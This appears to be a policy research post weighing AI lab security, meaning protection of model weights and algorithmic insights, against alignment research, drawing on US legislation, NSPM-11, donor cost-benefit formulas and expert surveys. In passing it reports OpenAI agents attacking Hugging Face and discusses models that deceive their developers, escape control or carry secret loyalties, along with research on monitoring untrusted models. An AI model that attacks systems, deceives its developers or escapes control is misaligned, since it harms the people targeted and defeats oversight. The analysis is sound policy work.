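- **A security playbook:** The Advanced AI Security Readiness Act of June 2025 would have the NSA write guidance on defending American AI. Office of Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer, Bipartisan Colleagues Introduce Legislation to Defend American AI Innovation* (2025) names two Republican and two Democratic sponsors. The Senate version covers weights, insiders and counterespionage, according to PYMNTS.
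- **The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI):** This Commerce Department office tests AI models. A House committee voted unanimously in June 2026 to put it into law with $20 million a year, up from at most $10 million. Obernolte called the sum insufficient and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).
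- **Distillation:** The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) would have the government identify foreign companies that distill closed American models, publish their names and allow sanctions against them. A House committee approved it 43–0.
- **Testing before release:** The American AI Security Act of September 2026 would make developers give the NSA full access to powerful models before release. Despite its name, the main provisions that Mills describes concern what a model could help an attacker do, not how well the lab guards it.
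- **An audit of weight security:** One House AI bill would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, examine how well model weights are protected, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

The last idea is modest but useful, because outsiders know so little about the labs' defenses.

Few of these proposals have made much progress. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list from August, shows only one AI bill that had become law, which concerns sexual images published without consent. The tracker omits a provision in the defense act for fiscal 2026 that directs the Pentagon to develop security requirements for the AI it buys. Those requirements could bind a lab in its work as a military contractor, but not in developing models for other customers.

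### Who can claim the credit?

The clearest evidence of the safety community's influence is Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Politico reported that December that RAND had helped draft the order and that the final text included reporting requirements RAND had recommended. RAND was receiving grants from Open Philanthropy, so donors can plausibly claim part of that success, though the order lasted less than 15 months.

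In California, advocacy groups can formally sponsor a bill, which usually means they helped write it and campaigned for it. The safety groups Encode and Secure AI Project were among the sponsors of SB 53. Encode and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety had earlier sponsored SB 1047, which would have required "reasonable" protection for model weights, including against sophisticated attackers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires developers to describe how they protect their models but does not require the protection itself.

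The EU also gave the community a direct role in drafting the code. Yoshua Bengio, who leads the *International AI Safety Report*, chaired the group that wrote its technical measures against serious risks.

The evidence of the safety community's influence on the federal measures of 2026 is mostly timing. In March, the think tank IAPS published a memo on distillation that recommended trade restrictions and sanctions. The distillation bill appeared in April with similar powers. IAPS welcomed the bill in a follow-up, *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), but wanted changes, such as clearing legal obstacles to cooperation between labs and barring federal agencies from using the offenders' models. In September, Representative Josh Gottheimer introduced a separate bill to keep Chinese open-weight models off government systems.

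IAPS may well have helped with some of this, but powerful people and groups wanted the same things. John Moolenaar, one of the distillation bill's two original sponsors, chairs the House committee on competition with China. FDD Action (2026), a national-security lobby group, endorsed the bill because distillation lets China get around controls on AI chips. American labs wanted protection from cheaper copies. Even the Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026), which criticized the bill mainly for defining theft too broadly by relying on companies' terms of service, agreed that existing laws were probably inadequate.

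| Request | Who made it | Result | Evidence of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports to the government on weight security | RAND | In Biden's 2023 order, rescinded in 2025 | Strong |
| A state duty to protect weights | Center for AI Safety's political arm, Encode | Vetoed in 2024 | Strong for the bill, but it failed |
| A state duty to disclose safety frameworks | Encode, Secure AI Project | In force in California | Strong |
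| A national sprint to SL5 | Nevo | Some similar measures in NSPM-11, but no sprint | Overlap only |
| Sanctions for distillation | IAPS | Approved by a House committee | Timing and overlap only |
| Naming AI as critical infrastructure | Americans for Responsible Innovation | No designation when the group asked in August 2026 | None |

The request in the last row would make AI the seventeenth sector that the federal government treats as critical, joining others such as communications. Companies in these sectors can get threat intelligence, security software and help after an attack, often for free. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the cybersecurity agency CISA to take charge. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, who expects agencies to fight over which of them would lead. The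 Cipher Brief piece had made much the same request over a year earlier.

The safety community's power is better judged by cases where it wants something that the labs and their political allies don't. It has mostly lost on the central question of a required level of protection. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the EU removed SL3 from its code, and Trump's order ruled out licensing. The community has done well at supplying ideas that others already had reason to adopt. That still helps, because a badly drafted measure can fail even when everyone supports it.

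### Does security win votes that other safety proposals don't?

The 43–0 vote on distillation and the unanimous vote on CAISI suggest that lab security has unusual appeal. Both Republicans and Democrats can support protecting American technology from China, whatever they think of the risk that an AI system escapes control. Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security also called for protecting American developers from foreign spies, so support for the idea has continued through a change of president.

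However, the votes are weaker evidence than they look. On the day it approved the CAISI bill, the same committee voted 29–0 to give academic researchers access to computing power, and it passed most of its other AI bills unanimously. Members of Congress often agree on bills that offer help and impose few burdens, and the distillation bill punishes foreign companies while requiring nothing of American labs.

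Other safety proposals have attracted both parties. In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed letting the government order labs to shut down dangerous models (Politico, *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms*, 2026). Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, planned to investigate OpenAI's role (IAPP, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, 2026). Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat, wanted to add rules on containing models to the FRONTIER Act (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Two years earlier, Senator Mitt Romney, a Republican, had led a bipartisan group behind the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act*, which would have created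 an office to review AI safety but never became law.

Security seems to have an advantage over the most demanding proposals. Steptoe lists only Bernie Sanders, an independent senator who votes with the Democrats, and the Democrat Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez as sponsors of a bill to halt the construction of AI data centers. But this compares a ban on construction with an offer of help. A fairer comparison would be between a binding security standard and an equally burdensome safety rule, and Congress has not voted on either. Anyone who ranks security highly because it is politically easy should expect much of that ease to disappear once a bill makes labs slow down.

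### What the security label costs

The Congressional Research Service sees an apparent shift in federal policy from AI safety, such as making systems act on human values, to AI security, such as protecting them from hackers. CAISI was called the AI Safety Institute under Biden, and the House bill would rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The shift also shows in Executive Order 14409, which covers models based on their hacking ability. A model that hides its goals from its developer but is mediocre at hacking could therefore escape the review.

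Military use is another drawback. NSPM-11 offers to protect labs, but it also tells agencies to adopt the most advanced models "without delay" and limits labs' control over what they sell. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster* reports that the memorandum bars vendors from disabling systems the military depends on. The memorandum also bars them from making significant changes to such systems without the government's approval. These rules protect soldiers from losing a tool during an operation. But if a lab discovered that a model it had supplied was behaving deceptively, it could not withdraw or repair the model on its own authority.

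Civil liberties groups also object to NSPM-11. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* criticizes it for replacing a Biden memorandum that emphasized human rights and privacy, and for giving agencies little guidance on how to protect either. A safety group that praises the security provisions may lose allies who see the whole document as a step backward.

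The safety community is not to blame for all of this. Trump had promised before taking office to rescind Biden's order, and he probably would not have kept an agency devoted to "safety" just because advocates preferred the word. Using the language of security may even have preserved some of the work. NSPM-11 directs agencies to prioritize research on making AI reliable and controllable, which includes problems that alignment researchers study. The FRONTIER Act's new security official would receive reports of stolen weights and also of models that deceive their developers or escape their control.

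## Which beliefs decide how high security ranks?

Security ranks highest for people who think a stolen model would give a rival something it couldn't soon build itself, and that more effort would prevent the theft. They must also expect the lab's own copy of the model to behave well, because otherwise there is little worth protecting. Someone who doubts any of this can reasonably put alignment research first. Two people who share every belief may still choose differently if one runs a government and the other has $10 million to give away.

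### Six beliefs

| Belief about | Security ranks higher if | Security ranks lower if |
|---|---|---|
| Automated AI research | It arrives soon, but late enough for labs to prepare | It arrives before labs can prepare, or decades from now |
| The main danger | It is misuse, or a hostile government with a copy of the model | It is the lab's own model, or one company or country gaining too much power |
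| A US lead | It makes the world safer | It makes no difference or does harm |
| Rivals that can't steal | They would need years to catch up | They would need months |
| Extra effort on security | It would stop most state spies | They would get in anyway |
| Extra effort on alignment | It would achieve little | It would achieve a lot |

The timing of fully automated AI research has the least obvious effect. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* collects lab leaders' predicted dates for it, which run from mid-2027 to as late as 2035. If it arrives in 2027, a secure data center that takes five years to prepare will not be ready, and only quick measures such as cutting the number of people with access deserve a high rank. If it arrives in 2032, an SL5 program that starts now could be ready, so the slow work is worth the most. If it arrives in 2045, labs can wait for better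 AI to do much of the job cheaply.

Beliefs about the main danger matter just as much, but experts don't single one out. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked experts to rate 24 risks. Even assuming pragmatic precautions, the experts put the chance of catastrophic harm above 10 percent for five, including dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and the centralization of power. Better lab security would help against weapons and cyberattacks but might worsen the centralization of power.

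Fear of misuse is the simplest reason to rank security highly. But Jordan adds that if labs were obviously insecure, they might realize that others would misuse a dangerous ability and decide not to create it. So far, labs have gone ahead while their security was near SL3.

### Brundage and Aschenbrenner

Brundage's claim that security is "even more urgent than safety" is about which to start first. It rests on his view that safety research can wait for AI's help more easily than the slow parts of security can. Someone who thinks the hard parts of alignment also need years of human thought has no reason to accept his claim.

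Brundage's work has since moved toward checking what labs do. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, reports that Brundage founded AVERI, which campaigns for outside audits of the top labs. In a January 2026 paper, Brundage (2026) and many co-authors warn that outsiders can't reliably judge developers' claims about either safety or security. His emphasis has changed more than his views, since an audit can expose weak security as well as weak safety testing.

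Aschenbrenner's ranking depends much more on the United States staying ahead. In Situational Awareness he argues that a lead of one or two years would leave a reasonable margin for safety work, while a lead of one or two months would mean a breakneck race with no margin. He considers a slight lead the dangerous case, so he isn't reassured by people who expect America to keep one even if its secrets leak. He also thinks that China might build computing capacity faster and proceed with less caution, so it could win even if a stolen model only brought it level with the United States.

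Critics say strict security would slow American labs down. Aschenbrenner answers that research at 90 percent of full speed, with the results kept secret, is better than research at full speed with everything instantly stolen. Most real cases lie between full secrecy and total theft. Suppose American labs make 100 units of progress a year and Chinese labs make 60 on their own. Security that stops every leak but slows the Americans by 10 percent leaves a gap of 30. Without it, the gap is 40 minus the progress that leaks. Security therefore widens the gap only if more than 10 units, a quarter of that 40, would otherwise leak.

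In 2024, Aschenbrenner expected American labs to be years ahead if they could protect their secrets. The best Chinese open-weight models are now only months behind. That could mean the secrets leaked, as he predicted, or that distillation and Chinese research would have closed the gap anyway. Someone who accepts the second explanation can agree with him that a two-year lead is valuable and still doubt that security would restore it.

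Aschenbrenner's ranking also assumes government action on a scale that hasn't happened. He cites a security expert who thought that China could probably still steal the weights after an all-out private effort to protect them, and that only something like a government project could cut the chance below 10 percent. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach compared the essays with events up to May 2026 and found that most of the technology forecasts had come true or were on course, but most of the political prescriptions had not been carried out. Congress had not spent trillions, and the labs had not merged.

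### Greenblatt's deadline

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has argued that labs need SL5 for their weights by the time AI makes AI research ten times as fast. By SL5 he means that a top-priority Chinese operation would have an 80 to 90 percent chance of failing to steal the weights over two years. Soon after AI reaches that point, he thinks labs would need similar protection for algorithmic insights and against unauthorized use inside the lab, such as foreign agents designing weapons on the lab's own chips.

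"Ten times as fast" can describe overall progress or only the researchers' work. If overall progress is ten times as fast, a thief gains an enormous amount from each month with the model. If only the researchers' work is ten times as fast, a shortage of chips may still hold progress back. Greenblatt accepts that stopping states from stealing the model might then not be the most important task, but he would still want SL5.

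In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. This suggests the threshold is still some way off, although METR measured progress only on well-specified tasks. Labs near SL3 are also far from the security Greenblatt thinks they will need.

Someone can believe that a lab must not proceed without SL5 and also believe that a donor's next grant would do more good elsewhere. In an interview recorded in February 2025, Greenblatt put the chance of AI automating AI research within four years at 25 percent. Asked what more people should work on, he began with methods for controlling models that might be misaligned. Security came up later, as one of many useful options.

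One commenter who had worked in formal security disputed the deadline itself, arguing that no known measures would protect a file in constant use against such an attacker for two years, and that labs would never adopt measures that strict. The commenter preferred to prepare for the consequences of theft, but doubted that labs would do that either.

### Guarding weights but publishing methods

Greenblatt is one of six authors listed on *AI 2040* (Tremlett, 2026), a July 2026 plan that treats weights and algorithmic insights in opposite ways. It comes from the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that also produced AI 2027. The plan would delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until 2040 by slowing research, forcing labs to be more open and spreading power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026).

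Under the *AI 2040 transparency plan*, a supplement, the United States and China would inspect each other's AI research under a formal agreement, and labs would immediately publish nearly all their code, methods and experiments. The plan still makes protecting weights from states a basic requirement, because leaked weights would help secret projects and increase misuse, but it describes a leak as not necessarily fatal.

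The supplement gives rough guesses of how much algorithmic progress would leak under three policies:

| Policy | Share that leaks |
|---|---|
| Publish nearly everything | 67% |
| Keep research inside a secure site, but let researchers come and go and publish redacted reports | 47% |
| Keep researchers on site and stop them communicating with anyone outside | 14% |

Its authors say they are not security experts. If the guesses are about right, ordinary secrecy saves only 20 percentage points, because researchers carry ideas out in their heads, and doing much better would mean confining the researchers. Publishing would let outside scientists check a lab's safety arguments. It would also remove much of the reason to race for better methods, since competitors would see each one immediately.

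Limits on outgoing data would help protect the weights, but the proposed limit is loose. At about 1 megabyte a second, 2 terabytes could leave in 23 days. All outgoing data would also go into a public database, so a thief would have to disguise the weights as something harmless.

A commenter on *AI 2040* called this openness "to some extent the opposite" of hardening labs against hackers and objected that nobody could reverse it. Another worried that people would use the published methods to make existing open-weight models dangerous.

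Greenblatt once wanted strict protection for algorithmic insights too. The plan appears to reverse that position, but it assumes a working agreement with China that limits the discovery of new methods. Without one, his earlier advice could still apply. The plan also has six authors, so it is weak evidence of what any one of them thinks about each detail.

Fear of concentrated power is another reason to favor openness. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a plan with four principles, one of which is that several companies in several countries should reach similar capabilities. On that view, a well-guarded American lead is a danger in itself. A METR employee writes in Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* that publishing training methods would also make it much harder for a company to give its models secret loyalties. The employee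 acknowledges that this would destroy very valuable company property and much of the US lead, and expects the world to settle for outside audits.

People with this fear reject secrecy about how labs build their models, but they still have reasons to protect weights. A secret loyalty is a form of tampering, and the plan would keep even researchers from directly viewing or copying the weights.

### A pause and open models

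Advocates of a pause disagree about leaks. Security ranks low under the beliefs in *Open source weaponry* (May 2025), which supports a worldwide halt to superintelligence and says that leaked information about AI companies might help bring it about. It also says that a few years of secret development by one organization probably would not be enough to solve alignment, and predicts that others would steal or reproduce the work in less than five years anyway.

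If governments agreed to a pause, labs would have few new methods to protect, but their existing weights would become more valuable, because a secret project could start from them instead of training its own model. Inspecting chips would probably matter most, with weight security close behind. A pause advocate might therefore rank security low today but raise it once a pause began.

Supporters of open models, such as Zuckerberg in 2024, often think theft matters less because they expect or want wide access anyway. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, which is sympathetic to openness, supports shrinking the gap between the models lab employees use and those available to the public. This would also reduce what a thief could gain. In the earlier example, releasing the model after one month instead of four would cut the thief's head start from eight months to five. But early release leaves less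 time for testing and for fixing software flaws.

### The next $10 million

The earlier formula for a good outcome was *a*(1 − *t* × *h*), in which *a* is the chance that safety measures work, *t* the chance of theft and *h* the chance that a theft is ruinous. To compare grants, divide each gain by its cost:

security gain per dollar = *a* × *h* × (fall in *t*) ÷ cost

alignment gain per dollar = (1 − *t* × *h*) × (rise in *a*) ÷ cost

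All the inputs are illustrative. Suppose *t* is 0.6, lowering it by one percentage point costs $50 million, and raising *a* by one point costs $100 million. A $10 million grant would then lower *t* by 0.2 points or raise *a* by 0.1 points. The three worldviews differ only in *a* and *h*, and the table shows how many percentage points each grant adds to the chance of a good outcome.

| Worldview | *a* | *h* | Security grant | Alignment grant | Better choice | What would flip it |
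|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thief is the main danger | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.126 | 0.046 | Security | Lowering *t* by a point costs over $137 million |
| The lab's own model is the main danger | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.018 | 0.046 | Alignment | Raising *a* by a point costs over $256 million |
| Rivals will soon catch up anyway | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.028 | 0.088 | Alignment | *h* is above 0.5 |

For people who mainly fear theft, security's rank depends on how far spending can reduce that risk. At $50 million per percentage point, cutting the chance of theft from 60 to 10 percent would cost $2.5 billion. Nevo's full-scale SL5 sites would cost tens of billions. If the same reduction cost $25 billion, each point would cost $500 million, and alignment would easily be the better investment. Some of that money would buy useful computing capacity, though, so not all of it would count as security spending. The first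 row therefore supports cheap shared tools more than buildings.

Pessimism about alignment can raise or lower security's rank. Believing that present methods will probably fail favors alignment research, as the second row shows, while believing that more research won't help favors security. But if *a* is 0.1, even perfect security leaves only a 10 percent chance of a good outcome, so someone who holds both beliefs has more reason to support a pause than either grant.

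In the last row, the ranking depends on how fast one believes rivals would catch up without stealing. If controls on chips and distillation widened the gap from months to years, *h* could rise above 0.5 and security would rank ahead. For someone who thinks the world is safer when several countries have the best models, *h* could even be negative, meaning that preventing theft would do harm.

The formula also assumes that the developer's safety measures and security must both succeed. *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* instead names information security as one of four interventions and explains how a big enough success in any one could put the world in a very good position, even if the other three were going badly. If the interventions can replace each other in this way, a donor should look for the one with the best chance of a big success, and the multiplier argument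 is somewhat weaker.

### What experts say when asked to compare

The best survey for this comparison doesn't clearly favor either side. For the IAPS study *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of technical research on AI reliability and security. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 of them rated at least one area. Most of these respondents worked in machine learning or computer science, and the survey team encouraged them to rate only areas they knew.

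Respondents rated their agreement with two statements on a five-point scale. The importance statement was that solving an area's core problems and applying the solutions would "significantly reduce the risk of severe harm" from AI. Severe harm meant more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic impact. The tractability statement was that about $10 million more over two years would lead to "significant, measurable advancements". O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings to rank the areas.

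| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Product | People rating it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.7 | 9 |
| Controlling untrusted models | 4.00 | 4.25 | 17.0 | 4 |
| Confidential computing and isolation | 4.57 | 3.43 | 15.7 | 7 |
| Weight security and key management | 4.50 | 3.25 | 14.6 | 4 |
| Eliciting latent knowledge (getting models to reveal what they know) | 4.25 | 3.25 | 13.8 | 8 |
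| Access control and interface hardening | 4.75 | 2.75 | 13.1 | 4 |

Weight security ranked slightly ahead of eliciting latent knowledge, a well-known alignment problem, but well behind monitoring and several kinds of testing. Only four people rated weight security, so its narrow lead means very little. If one of them had rated its tractability a point lower, its product would have been 13.5 and it would have ranked below eliciting latent knowledge.

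The survey's wording also affects the result. A threshold of 100 deaths includes disasters far smaller than the ones Aschenbrenner has in mind, and two years is too short for most hardware. O'Brien and colleagues recommend small grants for testing and oversight first, then coordinated security programs of more than $10 million over two to five years. They left out governance, so the survey can't show whether lobbying for a security law would be better than all of these.

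Surveys of officials might give a different picture. *AI and the Future of National Security*, from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), reports the views of 111 national security professionals on subjects such as loss of control and the military use of AI. The survey closed on July 15, 2026, just before the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident, according to IST's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*. The answers show how respondents see the dangers, but not how they would rank lab security against alignment research.

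### Who is choosing?

A ranking for society as a whole should count every benefit of the work, no matter who pays for it. Security does best in this kind of ranking, because it can come first even if the labs should pay for nearly all of it.

A funder has to subtract whatever the labs would have paid for without a grant. In the first worldview, $10 million for security adds 0.126 points. If two-thirds of the money only replaces a lab's own spending, the gain falls to 0.042 points, slightly less than the gain from alignment research. The same correction applies to alignment research that a lab would have paid for. But Arb Research puts safety teams at under 5 percent of staff at each of the five large AI companies it compares, so there is less spending to replace than those companies' size suggests.

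A government can vet staff, share secret intelligence, punish thieves and make every lab meet the same standard, none of which a grant can buy. Brundage addressed his ranking to an incoming administration, and it is more convincing as advice to a president than to a foundation. A security rule also uses little public money. It mainly takes political effort that the government could have put into another AI law.

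For a person choosing a career, differences in skill can outweigh differences in how much good each field does per dollar. In the third worldview, alignment does about three times as much good per dollar as security, but a network engineer who would be five times as productive in security as in alignment research should still choose security. A mathematician who would be five times as productive in alignment should choose alignment even in the first worldview, where security does almost three times as much good per dollar.
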